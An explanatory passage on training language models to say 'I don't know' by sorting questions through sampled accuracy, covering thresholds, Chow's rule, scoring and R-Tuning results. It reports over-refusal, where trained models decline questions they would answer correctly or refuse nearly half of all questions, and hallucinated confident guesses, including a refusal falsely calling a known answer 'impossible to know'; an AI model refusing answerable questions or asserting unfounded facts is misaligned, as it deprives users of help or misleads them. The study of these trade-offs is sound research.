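# Sorting questions into known and unknown by sampled accuracy to train language models to abstain

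## How a model is trained to say "I don't know"

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. When asked a factual question it cannot answer correctly, it often produces a fluent wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. One remedy is to train the model to abstain, which *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines as refusing to answer a query. In practice, a model that abstains usually writes some version of "I don't know".

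Training a model to say "I don't know" requires a set of questions it should answer and a set it should refuse. The right split differs between models, so researchers ask the model each training question several times and count how often it is right. They then train it to answer the questions it got right often enough and to refuse the rest. Most of the founding experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old.

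*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with 1,500 questions per model. Two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, tied on the share of responses that matched the subject, at 38.80%. Llama abstained on 31.20% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.00%, while Gemma abstained on 2.53% and hallucinated on 58.67%, about twice as often as Llama.

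Robertson and colleagues interpret the tie as equal breadth of knowledge, which is only roughly right. A response counted as a "match" if it resembled the subject's Wikipedia description in meaning and wording, but about half of the specific facts requested were still wrong or missing in both models' matching responses. Llama may also have refused some subjects that it would have described properly, in which case its knowledge was broader. Models can also abstain too often. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined nearly half of the questions, and according to the benchmark paper, this much abstention severely limits a model's usefulness.

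### Why reference answers teach guessing

Supervised fine-tuning is the standard way to turn a base model, which has only been trained on a large body of text, into one that answers questions. Researchers collect questions with reference answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each reference answer more probable after its question.

Some of those answers contain facts the base model never learned. A few passes over one example do little to teach the missing fact, but the model can still learn the form of the answer, such as responding to a question about a conductor with a conductor's name, without hedging. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues more generally that a model that imitates people who know more than it does will "silently roll the dice" when it lacks the information.

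Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a testable hypothesis. On unfamiliar training questions, they proposed, the model can still reduce its training loss by learning one "blind guess" that ignores the question:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target text for question $i$, and $L$ is the loss, the penalty for giving the target a low probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of targets among the unfamiliar examples. If those targets all state a name confidently, the model will do the same whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

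To check this, they trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with three different sets of targets, measuring unfamiliarity by the number of wrong answers in 12 samples from the base model. When every target was the reference answer, the trained model gave more wrong answers as test questions grew less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model gave that response more often instead. The third set had the same number of "I don't know" targets but assigned them to questions at random, and that model refused at the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. So the refusals in the training data have to be paired with the questions that this particular model gets wrong, and sampling its answers first identifies those questions.

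Training on reference answers may also make a model worse at questions it could already answer. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compared two versions of Llama 2 Chat 13B fine-tuned on 8,000 trivia questions. The versions differed mainly in whether the training target for questions the model could not answer was the reference answer or a refusal. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had generated and answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7% after training on reference answers, but only to 95.9% after training on refusals. Giving the original model a prompt that permitted refusal, without any training, lowered accuracy to 96.8%. Yang and colleagues assume that the damage comes from forcing the model to guess, and the difference between the two versions makes this plausible.

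Newer models still have this problem. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 crowd-sourced conversations and then asked it for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 4 times, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims it made. They then removed claims that the base model could not consistently recall from the training responses, replaced a response with a refusal when too little of it remained, and trained again. This time the model refused 252 times and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, but the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

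### The recipe

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe most plainly the procedure that the later methods share or modify. A case-study question from Yang and colleagues can illustrate it: which orchestral conductor married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*? The reference answer is Daniel Barenboim, who married the cellist Jacqueline du Pré.

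1. Sample several answers, typically ten, with randomness switched on. Llama 2 Chat named Simon Rattle on one attempt, Neville Marriner on another and Colin Davis on a third.
2. Grade each answer against the reference. The simplest grader is a program that looks for the reference answer inside the response. "Daniel Barenboim" appears in none of the three.
3. Compute the sampled accuracy, the share of sampled answers that are correct. Yang and colleagues print only three samples for this question; if the other seven were also wrong, the sampled accuracy is 0 out of 10.
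4. Apply a threshold $\tau$. A question with sampled accuracy of at least $\tau$ counts as known, and any other counts as unknown. Zero out of ten is unknown at every threshold in use.
5. Write the target text. For a known question this is usually a correct answer from the model's own samples, so that the target stays within what the model can already produce. For an unknown question it is a fixed refusal, such as "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question."
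6. Fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs of questions and targets, in the ordinary way.

Before training, with randomness switched off, the model answered the conductor question with John Gielgud, an actor, and described him as Elizabeth Taylor's husband. After training, it gave the refusal.

Suppose instead that three of the ten sampled answers had been Barenboim. The question would be partly known. A threshold of one in ten would label the question known, and a threshold of ten in ten would label it unknown, even for the same model. Both thresholds produce a binary label, "answer" or "refuse", and discard the count. A graded label keeps more of that information, for instance by having the model state 30% confidence with its answer.

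A setting called temperature controls the randomness in step 1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 1, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and gives the same answer every time.

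Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 to make their labels but tested the trained model at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), and Cheng and colleagues also used greedy decoding for nearly all their tests. This creates a mismatch between the labels and the tests. If a model gives the right name 40% of the time and each of six wrong names 10% of the time, its sampled accuracy will be about 4 in 10, but greedy decoding will probably return the right name every time. A strict threshold would then teach the model to refuse a question that it would have answered correctly in the test.

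Three sets of questions recur in this research. Most of the training data comes from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

The use of sampled accuracy to measure what a model knows goes back to 2022. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and trained a model to predict the share that would be correct (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022). Their label was GPT-3's average accuracy on each type of arithmetic question, which they measured from one greedy answer per question instead of repeated samples.

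### Counting what refusal costs

Once a model can abstain, every question ends in one of three ways: a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. To judge the training, one also has to know what the model would have done without it. Yang and colleagues therefore cross-tabulate each question's outcome before and after. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions, all of which the original model answered:

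| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (600) | 530 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong (400) | 10 | 150 | 240 |

The model now refuses the 60 questions at the top right, which it would have answered correctly. This is known as over-refusal. The 240 questions below them are avoided errors, so the model loses one correct answer for every four errors it avoids. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many correct answers one wrong answer cancels.

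Twenty questions switched between right and wrong as a side effect of fine-tuning, which changes answers as well as refusals. Yang and colleagues measure that damage separately, through accuracy, because getting worse at trivia is not the same as becoming more cautious.

Two other measures can be calculated without the "before" column. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 160 of 700, or about 23%, down from 40%. A pair of coverage and risk values is called an operating point, and a method with adjustable caution has many. If a failure to match the subject counts as the error, Llama's operating point on KGHaluBench was 69% coverage with 44% risk, and Gemma's was 97% coverage with 60% risk.

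A drop in coverage alone doesn't show that a model is good at choosing which questions to refuse. If the invented model had refused 300 questions at random, it would have lost about 180 correct answers and avoided about 120 errors, and its risk would have stayed at 40%. The model that Kang and colleagues trained on randomly placed refusals behaves this way.

### What "known" means here

In this research, a known question is one that the model answers correctly often enough. Yang and colleagues say they use this behaviour as a stand-in for knowledge because the correctness of an answer is easier to observe from outside than whether the model holds the knowledge. This method can label a question known when the model lacks the knowledge, or unknown when the model has it.

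A model can answer a question correctly without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right around 75% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing gets at least one of ten attempts right about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{10}$), so a threshold of one correct attempt in ten would classify nearly every such question as known.

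A model can also fail on a fact it has learned, sometimes just because the question is worded differently. Becker and colleagues try to avoid this problem by testing claims instead of questions. For each claim, another model writes five differently worded questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. By this test, Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4% of the claims in its training data that required knowledge.

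False beliefs are harder to handle. Suppose a model's training text consistently said that Abraham Lincoln was the first US president. The model would answer "Lincoln" ten times out of ten, the grader would mark all ten wrong, and the recipe would teach the model to say "I don't know" even though its answer never changed. Yang and colleagues accept this because they assume that, for general trivia, a wrong answer is more likely to be invented than to reflect a learned falsehood. The conductor question fits that assumption, since the model gave a different name each time.

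Their other printed example fits less well. It asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, and TriviaQA's reference answer is "True". The untrained model replied, in several wordings, that he was not or that there was no evidence of it. Yang and colleagues call the reference controversial because there is no conclusive evidence either way. A grader that follows the reference would still mark those replies wrong, and the question would go into the training set as one the model does not know.

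## What an accuracy threshold asks of the model

Setting a threshold means deciding how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Then $c$ is the price of an error: the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, answering earns on average

$$q - c\,(1-q) = (1+c)\,q - c$$

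Refusing earns 0, so answering pays whenever

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Conversely, a threshold $\tau$ implies a penalty of $\tau/(1-\tau)$ right answers for each wrong one. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer cancels one right answer. At 0.9 it cancels nine, and at 0.1 nine wrong answers cancel one right answer. No finite penalty gives a threshold of 1.0, so a rule that refuses every question the model sometimes gets wrong, taken literally, treats one error as worse than losing any number of right answers.

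In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) use the same scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. As the threshold approaches 1, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit, so questions with very high thresholds can outweigh the rest and destabilise training. To prevent this, they shrink all the rewards for such questions by a common factor. By the end of training, a right answer at a threshold of 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, instead of 1 and 9. This leaves the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the reward.

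### Chow's rule and confidence targets

C. K. Chow published the same rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject a doubtful item instead of guessing its class. In the usual formulation, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) follows, a correct classification has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss $d$ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to classify an item only if its most likely class has a probability above $1-d$. Setting $d = 1/(1+c)$ gives the formula above. For example, when $c = 9$, $d$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

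Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where the decision is the same whether the probability of a class is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8.

If everyone who will use the model agrees on the penalty for a wrong answer relative to abstaining, an accurate binary label contains all the information needed to decide whether to answer. A graded label might still help the model learn, since it carries more information per question, but it is most clearly useful when the penalty varies or is unknown at training time.

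Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied the rule to language-model tests. They argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give a refusal the same score as an error. They propose that each question's instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $\tau$ confident, because an error loses $\tau/(1-\tau)$ points and "I don't know" scores 0. They suggest confidence targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The paper mistakenly lists the penalty at 0.75 as 2, when the formula gives 3. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version in *Nature*, has the correct figure.

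The *Nature* version also gives a form of the rule that is easier to understand, in which an error scores 0, a right answer scores 1 and a refusal scores $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.75, guessing has a higher expected score than refusing only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues want the target stated in the instructions because, without it, there is no common standard for comparing models that make different trade-offs between right answers and errors, and no single model is best unless it is always right. A model trained on "answer" and "refuse" labels also has no stated target. Whoever prepared the labels decided how to weigh errors against right answers, and the user can't see or change that decision.

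The appropriate penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an expansion for an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which implies a penalty above zero but doesn't specify its size.

### A thousand questions

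The table below shows an invented set of 1,000 questions, grouped by how often the model answers each one correctly. The last row gives the number of right answers lost for each error avoided if the model refuses the whole group, which is $q/(1-q)$ for a group with accuracy $q$.

| Accuracy on each question | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 250 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
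| Right if answered | 0 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 250 |
| Wrong if answered | 250 | 120 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Right answers lost per error avoided | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4 | no errors to avoid |

A model should refuse a group when the number in the last row is below the price of an error. Here are the results of four policies, with their scores at three prices:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score at price 1/9 | Score at price 1 | Score at price 9 |
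|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 500 | 500 | 0 | 444 | 0 | −4,000 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 472 | 250 | −1,750 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 430 | 70 | 500 | 422 | 360 | −200 |
| Threshold 1.0 | 250 | 0 | 750 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

A threshold of 0.9 gives the same result as 1.0 here because no group lies between them. The formula correctly predicts the best policy for each error penalty. The wrong threshold can make a model much less useful. For a user who counts one error as cancelling nine right answers, a model with a threshold of 0.5 is worse than one that refuses every question, even though 86% of its answers are right.

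Refusing the questions the model never answers correctly avoids 250 errors and loses no right answers. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 avoids another 180 errors but loses 70 right answers. Raising it to 1.0 avoids only 70 more errors and loses another 180 right answers, or about 2.6 for each error avoided.

Comparing a strict model only with the untrained original, as many experiments do, can make an excessive threshold look good. Compared with answering everything, a threshold of 1.0 loses 250 right answers and avoids 500 errors, a net gain of 250 points if each right answer earns one point and each error loses one. But half of the avoided errors were on questions the model never gets right, where abstaining loses no right answers, and a threshold of 0.5 would have scored 110 points more.

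A threshold also sets a minimum accuracy for each question rather than for the average. He and colleagues define the user's goal as a minimum accuracy over all the answers given, and they show that a model meets this goal, and usually exceeds it, if it answers exactly those questions on which its accuracy is above the target. For 90% of its answers in the invented set to be right, a model could answer every question in the 1.0 and 0.8 groups, which gives 92.5%, and about a third of the 0.6 group as well. With a threshold of 0.9, it would refuse all of the 0.6 and 0.8 questions. That threshold suits someone who would give up nine right answers to avoid an error, which is a much stricter request than wanting 90% of the answers to be right.

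### The noise in ten samples

The tables assume that the true accuracy on each question is known. In practice, researchers usually estimate it from about ten samples. If the threshold is ten right answers out of ten, a question with a true accuracy of 0.9 passes with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If the threshold is one right answer out of ten, a question with a true accuracy of 0.1 passes unless all ten samples are wrong, which has probability

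$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Neither test separates questions sharply at its nominal threshold. A question with a true accuracy of about 0.93 has an even chance of passing the ten-in-ten test. That accuracy corresponds to a penalty for a wrong answer 14 times the reward for a correct one, rather than the infinite penalty implied by a threshold of 1. For the one-in-ten test, a question has an even chance of passing at a true accuracy of about 0.07, which corresponds to a penalty of 1/14 of the reward.

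Drawing more samples makes these tests less noisy, but it also shifts the accuracy they require. The requirement that every answer be right becomes stricter as samples are added. With 30 samples, a question needs a true accuracy of about 0.98 to have an even chance of passing, and the corresponding penalty for a wrong answer rises to 43. When the threshold is in the middle of the range, extra samples mainly reduce the noise.

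Sampling noise does fairly little damage when the threshold is near the middle of the range. Suppose a model with the 1,000 invented questions answers exactly those that get five or more right answers in ten samples. It will answer about 37 of the 100 questions with accuracy 0.4, which it should refuse, and refuse about 17 of the 100 with accuracy 0.6, which it should answer. It will misplace few questions from the other groups. The expected result is 435 right answers and 89 wrong ones, for a score of 346 with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, compared with 360 for perfect sorting. The loss is small because most of the misplaced questions lie close to the threshold, where answering and refusing have nearly the same expected score.

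Noise can also shift the best threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. In the invented set, for example, about 44 questions would get exactly one right answer in ten samples. Nearly all of them have a true accuracy of 0.2 and a few have 0.4, so their average true accuracy is 0.22, not 0.1. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.2, the threshold is 0.17. The raw estimate of 0.1 falls below it and favors refusing these questions, although answering them would raise the expected score. The correction from 0.1 to 0.22 depends on the mix of questions, so the best threshold for one training set may not be the best for another.

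### The model's own cut-off

Even perfect labels would not give the trained model the threshold that produced them. The training data pairs questions with answers or refusals but omits the sampled accuracy, so the model has to learn which features of a question go with a refusal.

Take a group of training questions that look alike to the model, and let $r$ be the share of them that have a refusal as the target. If the model gives a refusal probability $P$ throughout the group, the part of its training loss that concerns the choice between answering and refusing is

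$$-\,r \log P - (1-r)\log(1-P)$$

This loss is smallest at $P = r$, so if 40% of the group are refusals, the model learns to refuse with a probability of 40%. Kalai and colleagues describe the same tendency in pretraining, where minimising this kind of loss leads to calibrated probabilities, which match actual frequencies.

If the developer then samples from the model at temperature 1, it will refuse about 40% of such questions. Under greedy decoding, the outcome depends on how the model divides the other 60% among the openings of possible answers. The refusal is a fixed sentence, so its 40% all goes to one opening, while the answers may have many. Suppose that, for a question about a conductor, the model gives "Daniel" 25%, "Simon" 20% and "Colin" 15%. It will refuse because the refusal has the most probable first word, even though answering is more probable overall. If every training answer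 had begun with "The answer is", that opening would have had 60%, and the model would have answered.

If the answers divide evenly among $k$ openings, greedy decoding produces a refusal whenever

$$r > \frac{1-r}{k}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the answers all share one opening, the refusal needs more than half of the probability, but if they are split evenly among three openings, it needs just over a quarter. Two teams could therefore use the same questions, samples and threshold but get models that abstain at different rates, because one team wrote its answers as full sentences and the other as bare names. Kalai and colleagues mention a related difficulty in measuring confidence, since there may be exponentially many ways to phrase a correct response.

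Sampling noise adds to the effect. Under the one-in-ten test, questions with a true accuracy of 0.1 get a refusal as their target 35% of the time. A model that recognised such questions perfectly would refuse them with probability 0.35. Under greedy decoding, it would refuse all of them unless a single opening to an answer had a probability above 0.35. Its answers to such questions are likely to be scattered, so it will often refuse even though most of the labels were "answer". If the most common opening had a fifth of the answering probability, the model's cut-off would be at a true accuracy of about 0.16 instead of 0.1, which nearly doubles the implied penalty for a wrong answer.

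The ten-in-ten test can be too lenient. About 60% of questions with a true accuracy of 0.95 pass it, and their targets are all correct answers. If those answers share one wording, the answer outweighs the refusal by 60% to 40%, and the model answers every question with that accuracy, although the nominal threshold is 1.0.

These calculations are idealised, since a real model can only roughly distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. The less it can tell them apart, the more its refusals follow the overall share of refusals in the training data. Refusals also depend on the training method. Wen and colleagues describe work by Brahman and colleagues in which models refused too often after all their parameters were fine-tuned. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, reduced the problem.

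Training directly on rewards for right answers, refusals and errors doesn't guarantee the intended threshold either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, studied TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that by default gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. When they retrained with different rewards for refusing, which should have moved the threshold, the share of questions the model answered barely changed.

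Labeling questions by sampling but testing with greedy decoding also changes how many right answers the refusals lose and how many errors they avoid. If one exact wording has more than half of the total probability, each of its tokens must have more than half at its own step, so greedy decoding always produces it. Suppose every correct answer in the invented set has a single wording. The untrained model would then get all the questions in the 0.6 and 0.8 groups right under greedy decoding. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 would lose 250 right answers and avoid no errors, whereas the estimate from sampled accuracies was 180 right answers lost and 70 errors avoided.

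For the 0.2 and 0.4 groups, the greedy result depends on whether the wrong answers are scattered or concentrated on one name. Chow's rule uses the probability that the most likely answer is right, and the share of random samples that are right can be a poor estimate of it.

### The prices hidden in simple scores

Any single score computed over all the questions has to give a refusal some value relative to right and wrong answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Three common scores do this without stating a price:

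| Score | Value of a refusal | Implied price of an error | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Same as a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | Same as a right answer | No finite price | 1.0 |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | Midway between them | 1 | 0.5 |

On the invented set, overall accuracy is 50% whether the model answers every question or uses a threshold of 0.1, and it falls at higher thresholds. The hallucination rate is lowest at a threshold of 1.0, though a model that refused every question would do equally well. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate is highest at 0.5, at 36 points. The honesty score, the truthful rate and the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which some of the main experiments report, also imply relative weights for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

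Measuring accuracy only on the answered questions avoids having to assign a value to refusals. But a model can then get a perfect score by answering only the question it is surest of.

Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the cautious model has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) but also lower accuracy (4.95% against 72%). If each error cancels a fixed number of right answers, the cautious model is the better choice only when that number is above about 8.4. Even then, it may not be better at choosing what to refuse, because the other model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most sure of.

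The same thing happens with real models. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Overall accuracy favors o4-mini, but if a right answer earns one point, o4-mini scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than about a twelfth of a point. If a wrong answer loses a full point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2, both worse than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

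Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, while its errors rose to 76.7%. Its lower accuracy in the original test therefore came from its refusals rather than from weaker knowledge. If the new instructions mainly changed how often it guessed, its refusals had prevented about ten errors for every right answer they lost.

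An unstated penalty for wrong answers can also determine whether developers adopt a safeguard. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and refuse if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. The safeguard looks harmful on accuracy alone, but it raises the model's score if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. Accuracy also fell for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but all four models scored higher with the safeguard when a wrong answer lost one point.

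Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt made the models more cautious, but not cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

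## R-Tuning, where one answer decides the label

The simplest way to sort questions into known and unknown is to ask the model each one once. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a base model answer every training question once at temperature 0 and compared each answer with the reference. Questions with matching answers went into the "certain" set and the rest into the "uncertain" set. With one answer per question, the sampled accuracy is either 0 or 1, so every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same split.

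Since the answer comes from greedy decoding, the labels match the way researchers usually test the trained model. But the rule discards all other information about the model's confidence. When the model finds a right and a wrong answer almost equally likely, a small difference between them decides whether the question counts as known or unknown. Blind guessing would also get about a quarter of four-option questions labelled as known.

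### Two kinds of target

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of turning this split into training text. Their main method, padding, keeps the reference answer for every question. It then adds a fixed prompt, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", followed by either "I am sure" or "I am unsure". If a model had guessed wrong when asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, it would learn to write "Physics" and then "I am unsure".

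A model trained this way always answers, and the probability it then gives to "sure" indicates how far to trust the answer. Whoever deploys the model can choose a cut-off and hide the answers that fall below it. Under greedy decoding, the model will write "unsure" when more than half of the similar training questions had that label, which amounts to a cut-off of about 0.5.

Padding still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, a practice Kang and colleagues linked to confident guessing. Also, the answer before "I am unsure" is always correct in training but often wrong in use, so the model has to learn when to express doubt mainly from the question and gets no practice at spotting a wrong answer.

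The other method, replacement, swaps the answer to an uncertain question for a refusal, as in the recipe described earlier. Zhang and colleagues used 16 refusal texts, including "The answer is unknown" and "It is impossible to know". Many of these make false claims about the question. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know, although the reference answer is Paris. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because replacement discards usable reference answers and a model that gives either an answer or a refusal can be measured at only one operating point.

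### Ranking answers by confidence

Zhang and colleagues used three base models that are now old: OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. One of their datasets was ParaRel, which contains questions about simple facts, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. They trained on 5,575 questions from 15 of its domains, then tested on other questions from those domains (in-domain) and on questions from 16 new ones (out-of-domain). They split MMLU in a similar way, with 2,448 training questions. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on the same questions and reference answers without the statements of certainty.

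To compare models that answer everything, they ranked each model's answers from most to least confident and computed the average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of the $k$ most confident answers that are right, and $R_k$ is the share of all right answers that are among those $k$. Since $R_k$ rises only when the next answer is right, the sum is the average of $P_k$ over the right answers. If five answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the average precision is $(1 + 1 + 3/4)/3$, or about 0.92. If the two wrong answers come first instead, it is about 0.48, although the accuracy is still 60%.

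A random ranking gives an average precision close to the model's accuracy, so the score reflects both how much a model knows and how well it ranks its answers. It doesn't set a price for errors or choose an operating point. The table gives the scores in percent, with R-Tuning (padding) first and ordinary fine-tuning second:

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
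| ParaRel, in-domain | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

R-Tuning scores higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but most of the gains are small. On in-domain ParaRel they are under half a point, because the ordinary model's answer probabilities already ranked its answers well. OpenLLaMA-3B was close to guessing on MMLU, so neither version had much knowledge to rank.

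The large gains are all at 13B, and two of them are large mostly because the baseline was weak. Ordinary fine-tuning gave LLaMA-13B a lower average precision than LLaMA-7B on in-domain MMLU (51.93 against 58.16), even though the larger model got more questions right. Its average precision was also much lower on out-of-domain ParaRel (64.12 against 78.08), though its accuracy there was only slightly lower (41.8% against 43.4%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning helps larger models more and that ordinary fine-tuning may leave their confidence miscalibrated. They may be right, but a single bad training run at 13B would produce the same pattern.

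Results were also mixed when Zhang and colleagues trained one model on five datasets, adding HotpotQA, FEVER and WiCE, which supply a passage along with the question or claim. R-Tuning gained 10 to 16 points on HotpotQA, but it lost on MMLU at all three model sizes and lost 10 points on WiCE at 7B. It gained between 1 and 5 points on HaluEval, which was not in the training data. These gains modestly support the researchers' description of refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks.

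### Right answers hidden by the accuracy figure

For the replacement models, which can refuse, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on "willingly answered" questions, meaning right answers divided by answers given. On in-domain ParaRel, LLaMA-13B reached 87.06% by this measure, compared with 66.53% for ordinary fine-tuning. But it answered only 44.00% of the questions, while the ordinary model answered all of them. Multiplying accuracy by the answer rate gives the outcomes per 100 questions:

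| LLaMA-13B tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | Replacement: right / wrong / refused | Errors removed per right answer given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 66.5 / 33.5 | 38.3 / 5.7 / 56.0 | 1.0 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 41.8 / 58.2 | 23.0 / 7.2 / 69.8 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 43.0 / 57.0 | 24.4 / 18.1 / 57.5 | 2.1 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 51.2 / 48.8 | 32.5 / 15.8 / 51.7 | 1.8 |

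The replacement model's most impressive accuracy figure is on in-domain ParaRel, but there it also lost the most right answers for each error it removed. It gave 28 fewer right answers and 28 fewer errors than the ordinary model. If each error cancels one right answer, it scores slightly below the ordinary model on this dataset (32.6 against 33.1) and above it in the other three rows.

The in-domain ParaRel result looks much better when measured against the base model instead. Zhang and colleagues also report how often the base model was right on the questions that the trained model chose to answer, so we can calculate directly how many correct answers the refusals lost. Per 100 questions, the trained model refused about 7 that the base model would have got right and about 49 that it would have got wrong.

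The two comparisons differ because ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these questions from 41.5% to 66.5%. The test questions were new, so the training probably taught the model what kind of answer ParaRel expects more than it taught new facts. R-Tuning takes its labels from the base model, before this training, so it marks as unknown many questions that the model could have answered after a little training. On in-domain MMLU, where ordinary fine-tuning barely changed LLaMA-13B's accuracy, the two comparisons nearly agree, at 2.2 and 2.1 errors per right answer.

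A model can also be more accurate on the questions it answers yet still choose poorly which ones to refuse. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B answered 9.56% of in-domain MMLU questions and got 46.35% of those right, up from 33.25% with ordinary fine-tuning. But the base model would have been right on about 25% of the questions that the trained model refused, compared with 27% of all the questions. The trained model therefore refused questions almost at random, apart from a small group that it answered somewhat better.

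The tests on unanswerable questions have a similar limitation, because they include no answerable questions and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues asked their models questions such as how long the "Leogoteo", an invented animal, lives in the wild. Padding models expressed doubt on 87% to 99% of such questions, and replacement models refused at least 97%. The baselines refused at most 35%, even though they were allowed to refuse.

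### Learning uncertainty in training

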